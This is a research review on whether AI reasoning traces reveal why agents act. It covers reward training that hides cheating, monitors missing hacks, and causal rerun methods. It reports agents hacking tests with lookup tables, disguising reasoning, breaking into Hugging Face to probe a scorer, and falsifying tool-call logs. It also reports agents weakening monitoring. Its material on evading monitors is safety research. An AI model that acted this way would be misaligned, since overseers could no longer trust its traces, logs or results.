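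Training puts direct pressure on a trace when the reward depends on the trace's text. In the best-known case, Baker and colleagues penalized traces that revealed cheating, and the agent kept cheating but stopped revealing it. A reward for brevity also puts direct pressure on the trace, although it isn't intended to hide anything. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained GPT-OSS-120B to give correct answers with shorter traces. A language model rated how much of the necessary reasoning each trace contained and how readable it was. After 200 training steps, the combined rating on graduate-level science questions had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4.

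When the reward depends only on the final output, pressure on the trace is indirect. One possible route is that the same model writes both the output and the trace, so training on one can change the other. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) mentions this as a concern from earlier work.

Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems, rewarding it for correct answers, and tested it on problems with wrong hints added. As training went on, the responses that followed a hint mentioned it less and less often, even though the training problems contained no hints.

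### Rewarding the wrong behaviour

Yan and Hewitt studied a more common problem, a reward that doesn't match what the developer wants. They trained two copies of each model on the same prompts, one with a correct reward and one with a faulty reward. The models were gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's 30-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Nano.

On the coding task, the prompt asked for a correct solution to a programming problem with ten tests. The correct reward went to code that passed all ten. The faulty reward went only to code that passed at least one test and failed at least one. Such submissions counted as hacks. The three models hacked in 59% to 67% of attempts with the faulty reward and in 11% to 15% with the correct reward, where the hacks were presumably ordinary mistakes.

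A monitor then read the task and the trace, but not the code, and judged whether the model was pursuing the stated goal. Across the coding task and two others, it flagged only 18% of the hacks on average. One of the other tasks set a word limit but rewarded the model for exceeding it. The model sometimes produced a trace that was mainly about staying within the limit, then wrote three times the permitted length.

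Replacing a weak monitor, gpt-4.1-mini, with the stronger gpt-5.6-luna raised the two monitorability scores by only 0.09 and 0.12 on average. The stronger monitor helped on coding when the trace contained a draft of the solution, because it could check the draft against the problem and detect errors. But in some training runs, the gpt-oss traces shrank to phrases such as "Output code", which left the monitor nothing to check. For gpt-oss-20b, the variation between runs was as large as the average score.

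A draft of the code in the trace shows what the model is about to submit, but not why. The draft helps a monitor that sees only the trace. A developer reviewing an agent's edit already has the code, so the draft would add little unless the trace also included the reason for the bug.

The faulty coding reward was also unusual because fully correct code earned nothing. Weak tests in a real project normally pass a correct fix as well as a hack, so an honest agent can still earn the reward. The model here was under much stronger pressure to depart from the prompt. The final scores show that monitorability was low after training, but not that it had fallen. The shrinking of the traces is better evidence that the reward did damage.

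Monitorability can also fall when the prompt doesn't contradict the reward. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt but still rewarded long answers, monitorability fell for two models and rose for gpt-oss-120b, whose traces listed more of the topics it was going to cover. Such lists can also influence the output without revealing the reward. When traces from the original training, which included the word limit, were pasted into a model that hadn't had this training, it exceeded the limit about as often as it did with traces that openly stated the goal of writing too much.

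### Training a model to state its reward

One response is to train the model on traces that admit the influence. According to Yan and Hewitt, Turpin and colleagues did this in 2025 by rewriting traces to explicitly mention a cue. The rewriting requires knowing the cue, and developers often don't know in advance how a model will cheat.

Yan and Hewitt's alternative, reward description training, uses the training run to infer the fault. They saved outputs and rewards every ten steps, then gave another model the five prompts on which rewards had varied most. That model wrote eight guesses about what the reward favoured. The researchers added each guess to an untrained model's prompt and kept the one that raised the model's reward most. For coding, one correct description was that the reward favoured solutions that would fail at least one valid test.

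They then restarted training from the original model. For half of the attempts at each prompt, they included the description in the input but updated the weights as though the model had written those attempts without it. The model thus learned to state the objective in its trace when it saw only the ordinary prompt.

The table gives the coding results. "Hacks detected" is the modified g-mean² described earlier, with the faulty reward in place of the cue. "Reward recognised" multiplies the share of runs flagged from the model with the faulty reward by the share cleared from the model with the correct reward.

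| Measure on the coding task | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack rate, ordinary training | 67% | 61% | 59% |
| Hack rate, description training | 55% | 59% | 66% |
| Hacks detected, ordinary training | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Hacks detected, description training | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Reward recognised, ordinary training | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Reward recognised, description training | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.97 |

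The two scores differ partly because code that failed every test didn't count as a hack. The model could write in its trace that it needed to produce a buggy solution, and the monitor would lose credit for flagging it if the code failed every test. Across all three tasks, the share of hacks that the monitor flagged rose from 18% to 85%.

Statements like this seem to affect what a model does, since an untrained model hacked 28 percentage points more often when given the new coding traces than when given the old ones. But the trained models still hacked about as often as before, and they now stated a harmful goal before acting on it. A developer would probably want to use the description to fix the reward, and the model would then have less to disclose. Description training also caused false alarms in models with the correct reward, mainly on a task that involved judging other models' responses.

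### Making the output depend on the trace

Jia and colleagues tried to make shortcuts pass through the trace without telling the model what to write. They left the attempts and rewards unchanged, and altered only how training updated the weights, in four ways:

- Update Mask prevents the answer from drawing directly on the prompt during the update.
- Gradient Mask lets the answer draw on the prompt, but doesn't strengthen that connection.
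- CoT Gradient lets only the positions in the trace contribute directly to the weight changes.
- FACT disturbs the model's activations on the prompt in a direction that increases the training loss, so that relying on them becomes less dependable.

They tested these methods on Gemma3-4B, which had to repair faulty programs and was rewarded for passing tests it could see. The model learned to submit lookup tables, programs that return the expected output for each visible test. It soon passed nearly all the visible tests, but only about 32% of the hidden ones.

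With ordinary training, the model almost never disclosed the lookup table in its trace, and Gradient Mask didn't help. The other three methods raised disclosure substantially, CoT Gradient most steadily. None of them stopped the model from using lookup tables. The main measure of disclosure was whether the trace also contained lookup code, so here too the model could score well by drafting the action without admitting that it was cheating.

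An arithmetic test gives better evidence that the training changed how the model reached its answers. Jia and colleagues gave Gemma3-1B hints that were correct 75% of the time, then changed the hint's value in either the prompt or the trace to see which change affected the answer more. With ordinary training, changing the prompt increasingly had the larger effect. After training with CoT Gradient or either mask, changing the trace had at least about as much effect as changing the prompt. CoT Gradient also made the model considerably more accurate when the hint was wrong, so it partly reduced the model's reliance on hints as well as exposing it.

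In the experiment with hint-free mathematics training, around 90% of the responses that followed a hint still contained it when the model was trained with CoT Gradient. This model solved ordinary problems as well as before, and it followed wrong hints about as often as the model with ordinary training.

Neither mask was practical in the mathematics experiment because the computing resources they need grow with the square of the text's length, and a coding agent's context can be far longer. A more basic difficulty may be that an agent's edit often has to copy lines from a file exactly. If training discouraged the agent from drawing on the file directly when writing the edit, it would have to copy more of the file into its trace, or its edits might get worse.

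Anwar and colleagues changed the reward instead. They compared how probable an output was after its own trace with its average probability after all the traces sampled for the same prompt:

reward = (1 / length of output) × log [ *p*(output | prompt, own trace) / average *p*(output | prompt, any sampled trace) ]

Suppose a test edit has a probability of 0.8 after the trace that preceded it and 0.2 after the only other trace. The average is 0.5, so the reward before dividing by length is log(0.8 / 0.5), or about 0.47. If both traces contained only "Output code", the probabilities would be equal and the reward would be 0. The reward is therefore higher when traces distinguish between possible actions.

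This reward does not require traces to be true, and a model could earn it by developing a private code in its traces. The researchers discouraged this by penalising the model for changes to the outputs that tend to follow a given trace. They also concentrated training on the least informative traces.

The method was tested on a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had learned in separate training to pass visible tests while evading a monitor that read its traces.

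| | Before repair | Reward alone | Reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions that hacked | 86.3% | 10.7% | 26.6% |
| Submissions that passed the hidden tests | 11.2% | 20.7% | 48.6% |
| Hacks that the monitor flagged | 1.4% | 54.5% | 37.4% |
| Honest submissions that it flagged | 2.9% | 20.1% | 3.9% |

With the penalty, undetected hacks fell from about 85% of all submissions to roughly 17%, mostly because the model hacked less. If the monitor had still caught only 1.4% of hacks, the decline in hacking alone would have brought the figure down to about 26%. The monitor still missed well over half of the remaining hacks. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their method can work either by revealing a strategy or by replacing it with another.

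On the shortened traces of GPT-OSS-120B, the method recovered 56% of the lost rating on science questions and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered 24% of the lost rating.

### Removing reasoning after the answer is available

Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, wanted to reduce the text a model writes after it could already give the right answer. Before reinforcement learning, they made the model answer at points throughout its traces and marked every step after the first correct answer. They then trained a probe to recognise these steps from the model's activations. During reinforcement learning, attempts with a high average probe score received no reward and had no effect on the update. To keep the scoring stable, they ran each new trace through a fixed copy of the original model and applied the probe to that copy's activations.

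A trace counted as faithful if the probe flagged no part of it. On multi-step tool-use tasks, the number of faithful traces rose only from 2 to 10 of the 68 tested (2.9% to 14.7%). The average share of planning blocks that the probe flagged fell from 53% to 47%, with overlapping margins of error. The most visible change was in the number of traces where the model made its tool call after a single block of reasoning, which rose from 1 to 8.

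The effect was larger on competitive programming, where the share of faithful traces rose from 73% to 92%. In GPT-4.1's ratings, made without access to the probe's scores, the share rose from 49% to 73%. The final model solved 24 of 131 problems, compared with 28 after ordinary training, a difference that could be due to chance. A simple length penalty shortened the traces but increased the share that the probe flagged, so brevity alone doesn't explain the improvement.

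Parekh and Goyal point out that "faithful" has a narrow meaning here. An agent could pass if it writes one false reason for editing the test and edits it immediately, and could fail if it gives the true reason and then double-checks its edit. Their commitment point is also the first moment when a forced answer is correct, but Okcu and colleagues found that a model's preference can switch several times before it settles. The method may therefore remove some text written before the model settled.

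Mendi and Bent also failed to reward the right property. They gave a bonus for decisions that depended on the trace, but this didn't make the decisions depend more on the trace's content.

### Shaping a trace on instruction

A model might also alter its trace deliberately. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, published in March 2026, introduced CoT-Control, a set of tests that give a model a problem and an instruction about its trace, such as answering a genetics question without writing "chromosome" in the trace. The score is the share of traces in which the model follows the instruction.

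According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, most of the models tested scored below 10% on controlling their reasoning traces, with a range from 0.1% for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models controlled their final answers much better, scoring between 37.8% and 69.3%. When told not to write "XOR", GPT-5.2 noted in its trace that it had already done so, then wrote it four more times. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers cut the trace scores by more than a factor of ten. At that point, training appeared to make it harder for models to deliberately disguise their reasoning.

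GPT-6 Astra is an exception to this pattern. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra obeyed the instruction in 60.9% of traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens. At the same length, GPT-5.6 Sol obeyed it in 16.1% of traces and GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%. The length restriction matters because longer traces are harder to control. Astra became better at obeying the instruction during reinforcement learning.

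In one test, Astra had to name the official known as the "masked man on the white horse" while thinking about anything except the question. Its trace described sunlight on a wooden desk, and it still answered correctly. But the question needs recall more than reasoning, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside unrelated text. These scores measure what a model can do when asked, so they don't show that it disguises its traces in ordinary work. Still, *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) reports that training models to write their reasoning in the style of different personas made them harder to monitor, even without any instruction to hide anything.

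### What developers report

OpenAI has committed to not putting direct pressure on the traces of its most advanced reasoning models, according to The Decoder. In May 2026, however, it published an investigation into cases where it had accidentally graded traces during reinforcement learning. OpenAI presented evidence that the grading had not damaged monitorability. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation outside OpenAI, mostly agreed with the analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

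Anthropic has had similar accidents. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* cites Anthropic's own disclosure that a technical error exposed about 8% of traces to the reward function for Claude Mythos. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed a much smaller number of Opus 4.6 traces, mostly near the end of training. Exposure can put direct pressure on traces, but the 8% figure doesn't show how much the text of the traces changed the rewards, or what the models learned from it.

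OpenAI is "fairly confident" that Astra's training involved no significant direct grading of traces. Yet in OpenAI's standard tests, Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most trace lengths. Most of the gap came from shorter traces that left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needed. Astra also produced empty or nearly empty traces more often. The gap mostly closed when OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length. It remained in a test of destructive actions and in a test of health questions, where a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers but the trace gave a rationale that looked independent of that opinion.

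In a test built around impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a workaround for a restriction as ordinary code modularisation, while Sol more openly described bypassing it. OpenAI doesn't think Astra's wording was necessarily deliberate. A developer reading such a trace would learn what Astra was changing but could easily miss why the change was a problem.

Monitors that could read traces still did substantially better in these tests than monitors that saw only actions, so adding the trace doesn't generally make a monitor worse, as it did in the UK result. Astra's actions were also easier to judge on their own than Sol's, partly for reasons that had little to do with openness. In one exercise, both models leaked the same confidential figures, but Astra was caught more often because it hid them less skilfully.

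OpenAI hasn't established why Astra's traces became easier to control. It is quite confident that the model's architecture isn't responsible, and it found that the change accompanied a growing ability to complete tasks without any written reasoning. That connection would make sense if training rewards outcomes, because an agent that no longer needs to work through a problem in writing can receive as much reward with a nearly empty trace as with a full one. OpenAI is now looking for training methods that encourage monitorability without teaching models to hide. It says it will not let monitorability decline further beyond a certain limit unless it can show in new ways that its models' good behaviour extends to new situations.

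To make such changes easier to track, OpenAI has released much of its test suite and added results to the system cards of four earlier models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking. It hopes other developers will report the same measures. Until they do, outsiders can't easily tell whether Astra's decline is specific to one company's training or common to the newest models.

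## How can the reasons in a trace be checked?

However training has affected a trace, an investigator can treat a reason in it as a hypothesis about what caused the action and test it by rerunning the agent. Suppose the login agent edited the failing test instead of the code. It wrote in its trace that the test was outdated because it didn't use the new credential lifetime recorded in the project's changelog. The changelog does contain that entry, but the task description also contains the line about a release in an hour, and the investigator suspects that the deadline mattered more.

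### Rerunning the agent from before the edit

The investigator first restores the agent to a state saved just before the trace that led to the edit, with the same model, files, messages and tool results. A state saved after the trace would already contain the decision, so nearly every rerun would make the same edit.

The agent then continues from this state 200 times, with fresh random sampling each time, and the investigator counts the runs that edit the test. The investigator repeats this with four altered copies of the state. One lacks the deadline, one lacks the changelog entry, and one lacks both. The fourth lacks an unrelated line of similar length, which shows how much any small change to the text affects the count. The results below are invented.

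| Version of the saved state | Runs that edited the test | Rate, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 132 of 200 | 66% ± 7 |
| Unrelated line removed | 130 of 200 | 65% ± 7 |
| Changelog entry removed | 124 of 200 | 62% ± 7 |
| Deadline removed | 52 of 200 | 26% ± 6 |
| Both removed | 10 of 200 | 5% ± 3 |

The standard error of a rate *p* measured over *n* runs is √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*), and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that. For a difference between two rates, the standard error is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, and the 95% margin is again 1.96 times that.

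Removing the deadline lowers the rate by 40 percentage points, with a margin of error of 9 points, so the deadline clearly matters. Removing the changelog entry lowers it by 4 points with the same margin, so the true effect could be anywhere from a fall of 13 points to a rise of 5. The investigator would need about 1,100 runs of each version to reduce the margin to 4 points.

The last row shows that once the deadline is gone, removing the changelog entry lowers the rate from 26% to 5%, a difference of 21 points with a margin of 7. The stated reason can therefore influence the agent, but it makes little difference when the deadline is also present. A fair reading is that the agent gave a real consideration and left out a more important one. Without this version, an investigator might have dismissed the stated reason as pure rationalisation. Some other cause must explain the 5% of runs in which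 the agent still edits the test, and comparing these versions can't identify it.

The counts describe what the agent tends to do from this state. They can't show whether the deadline was decisive in the original run.

Removing the changelog entry tests whether the fact mattered, not whether writing it down did. To test the writing, the investigator could restore the agent to the point in its trace just before it claims that the test is outdated, then run it 200 times from there. Suppose 120 of the continuations make the claim again and 84 of those (70%) edit the test, while 44 of the other 80 (55%) edit it. The 15-point gap has a margin of error of 14 points, so it is barely distinguishable from chance. The investigator also didn't control which continuations made the claim, so whatever led the agent to omit it may also have led the agent not to edit the test.

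### Choosing what to change

Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, works out how to attribute an agent's decision to one of its steps. The paper uses five kinds of intervention, taken from earlier work by Jaineet Shah. Applied to the login agent, they would be:

- resampling a step, so that the same model chooses again from the same context
- forcing an action, such as making the agent open the changelog
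- forcing an observation, such as having the tool return a changelog without the entry
- altering the context, such as removing the deadline
- altering the policy that chooses the actions, for instance by swapping the model.

Mahale relies mainly on resampling and avoids deleting steps, because deletion puts the agent in a situation it would not normally meet. If the investigator deleted the step in which the login agent read the changelog, the agent's later reasoning would cite an entry it had apparently never seen, and any change in its behaviour might be a reaction to that gap. Resampling replaces the step with another that the same agent could have taken, such as checking when someone last changed the test.

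Resampling can still mislead if the investigator compares the reruns with the wrong baseline. Mahale shows this with an artificial chain of four steps, each with a value of 0 or 1. The second step retrieves information, and the fourth is a tool call that copies the retrieved value 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of the second and fourth values. The first and third steps are random and affect nothing.

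In the original run, the outcome was 1. If the investigator resamples the retrieval and reruns the rest of the chain, the average outcome is 0.5. Resampling the useless first step also gives an average of 0.5, because the rerun draws a new value for the retrieval as well. Measured against the original run, both steps have an effect of −0.5.

Mahale's remedy is to reuse the original run's random numbers for every later step. The useless step then has an effect of exactly 0, while the retrieval's effect stays at −0.5. The login example avoids the problem by using 200 reruns of the unchanged state as its baseline instead of the single original run, so later steps vary equally in both groups. Unlike reusing the random numbers, this comparison measures the agent's general tendency rather than what happened in one particular run.

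An effect of 0 doesn't prove that a step did nothing. In about one run in ten, the tool call in the artificial chain reverses the retrieved value. In those runs, changing the retrieval raises one half of the outcome and lowers the other by the same amount, so the total effect is 0 even though the retrieval has a direct effect of 0.25 in one direction or the other. In the login example, reading the changelog might make the agent more likely to edit the test but also prompt an extra check that reveals a fault in the code. A zero also appears when the agent would take the same action every time, as it would if the investigator restored the agent to a point after the trace. Mahale regards that zero as a missing measurement.

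Which step is identified as the cause also depends on the question being asked. Shah's rule selects the last step with a clear effect, which was the tool call in all 60 runs of the chain. Under Mahale's method, the step with the largest effect was the retrieval in 52 of those runs. Someone who reports "the cause" of an edit should specify whether they mean the step where the outcome was settled, here the tool call, or the step that affected it most, usually the retrieval.

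The arithmetic is sound, but Mahale tested the method only on artificial chains. The draft includes a detailed plan for an experiment on a real system, but Mahale had no suitable one to run it on. The work therefore doesn't show how often opposing effects cancel in a coding agent.

### The records a rerun needs

An investigator can do any of this only if the harness saved enough data during the run. Mahale lists twelve requirements, and the table shows the ones that make a rerun possible.

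| Record | Why the investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| The order of the steps and which earlier output each one used | To know which state to restore |
| The type, input and output of every step | To have an original to compare with any replacement |
| A fixed rule for scoring the outcome, with no model in it | To keep a judge's own randomness out of the result |
| A source of randomness for each step that doesn't depend on the context | To reuse the original random numbers |
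| The probabilities of the possible next tokens | To keep the altered run close to the original |
| The model version, software and hardware | To separate the agent's behaviour from changes in the system running it |
| The files and other outside state that each tool read | To rerun the agent in the same environment |
| Which tools have effects that nobody can undo | To avoid repeating those effects |

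Including the source of randomness takes no extra resources if engineers plan for it, but they can't add it after the run. The token probabilities take the most resources. They matter because a small change in context shifts them slightly, and the same random number may then select a different token. In Mahale's simulations of one such shift, the best matching method, which needs the probabilities, kept the same token 82% of the time. Sharing only the random number kept it from less than 1% to 63% of the time, depending mainly on vocabulary size.

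Making the model always pick its most probable token doesn't guarantee an exact repeat either. Mahale cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 such runs of one prompt produced 80 different texts, because the server's calculations varied slightly with its load. The investigator therefore has to rerun the unchanged state to measure this variation, and shouldn't count a difference smaller than the variation as an effect.

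According to Mahale, most logging tools already record enough to reconstruct the order of events, but the EU's AI Act doesn't require the additional records needed for a rerun. For most of the uses it classes as high-risk, such as credit scoring, the Act sets no minimum content for logs. It also lets companies discard logs after six months but requires them to keep technical documentation for ten years.

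A developer using a hosted model can save the repository and the tool results, but the raw trace and the token probabilities usually stay with the provider. The simple comparison of action rates can be run without the trace or the probabilities, as long as the provider still offers the same model and accepts the saved context.

### Adding the activations

Rerunning the agent tests causes that someone already suspects. Its activations may suggest other causes, or show that its computation represented something the agent never wrote down. For example, a probe trained to recognise time pressure might give a high reading just before the login agent's edit, although the trace never mentions the deadline.

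That reading might only reflect what is in the prompt, as with the early probes of tool choice. The 200 reruns of the unchanged state avoid this problem because they all contain the deadline. The investigator can check whether the reading was higher in the 132 runs that edited the test than in the 68 that didn't. But the traces also differ between runs, so the reading might only reflect their wording.

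The investigator could next suppress the probe's direction and rerun the agent. If the rate of test edits fell from 66% to about 26%, and suppressing random directions left it near 66%, this would be good evidence that the deadline acted through that part of the computation. If nothing changed, the deadline could still have acted through another part, since a probe can read information that doesn't control the action. Neither result would show that the agent meant to hide the deadline.

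HACKTRACE has a similar limit, since its monitors could tell from activations that Qwen3-8B was attempting a shortcut, but not why.

Some categories that developers use include a causal claim. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reserves the term "oversight gaming" for cases in which the model reasons about oversight and then acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the evaluation. As with the login agent and the changelog, a reader of the trace can't tell whether the model acted on the reasoning without changing something and running the model again.

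### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Decoder reported at first that they did so to steal solutions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a different main motive.

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the raw reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. They also received over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an improvised message board. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and roughly 700 had joined the attack.

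Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had found another way to produce the right answers, but believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject those answers. METR concludes that they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's set-up had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. Their belief was false, like the login agent's belief about where `auth.py` was, but it could still be the real reason for the attack.

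METR had GPT-5.6 Sol label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It tagged 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of other agents' attempts. When limited to one primary motive per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. If the 100 had been a random sample, the margin of error on this 30-point gap would be about 18 points, so sampling error wouldn't explain the gap. Labeling errors are a bigger concern, because the investigators had no time to check the labels carefully and found the two motives hard to separate. For example, an agent might want another agent's record to see how the scorer had treated it.

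Other evidence supports METR's conclusion. Many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution, so they would have had little use for a stolen one. In the day and a half before the attack, most activity on the board was about ways to fool the evaluation. One important coordinator seemed to lose interest when the attack revealed nothing that would help its plans, though its transcript ended soon afterwards.

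Agents were also often candid in their traces, writing that the attack was outside their task. One justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it." A search for agents planning to manipulate their own reasoning to fool the scorer found none. This makes deliberate disguise less likely, but the agents could still have left out influences they had no reason to write about. For example, one researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate with other agents in some situations. That might explain why so many joined in, but METR couldn't investigate it under the agreed scope.

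In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had tampered with tool calls, so that the log showed an output the command hadn't produced or a command that never ran. METR found only small, obvious tests of this tampering but couldn't rule out subtler uses. A stated reason can't be checked against the log at a step where the log is false. The digital fingerprints that Mahale proposes for logs wouldn't solve this, because they can show that nobody changed an entry after the system recorded it, but not that the entry was true.

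The investigators also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the material, and they sometimes took a while to notice its errors. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading. In one case, it described a malicious change by an innocuous label without making clear that the label was deceptive. About 5% of the attacking agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR could not rule out that the instances it used as analysts had misled it. Readers of traces can be too easily persuaded by them, which is also one possible explanation for the UK monitoring result.

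The largest gap is that METR could not test the motive by experiment. About 95% of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI deactivated and closed to its own researchers after the incident, so METR couldn't resample the model's decisions or read its activations. With access, investigators could have restored agents to the moment before they joined the attack, inside a sealed copy of the environment, and told half of them that no scorer would read their transcripts. If the scorer was the motive, fewer agents in that half should have joined. The experiment would still have been difficult, because each agent was responding to messages from hundreds of others, which the copy would have had to reproduce.

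METR's description of what the agents wrote and did is therefore well supported, but its explanation of why they did it, though plausible, is untested. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that two of its internal coding agents had weakened its monitoring. OpenAI could read the agents' reasoning but had no satisfying explanation, and it planned to use paired tests, resampling and activation probes.
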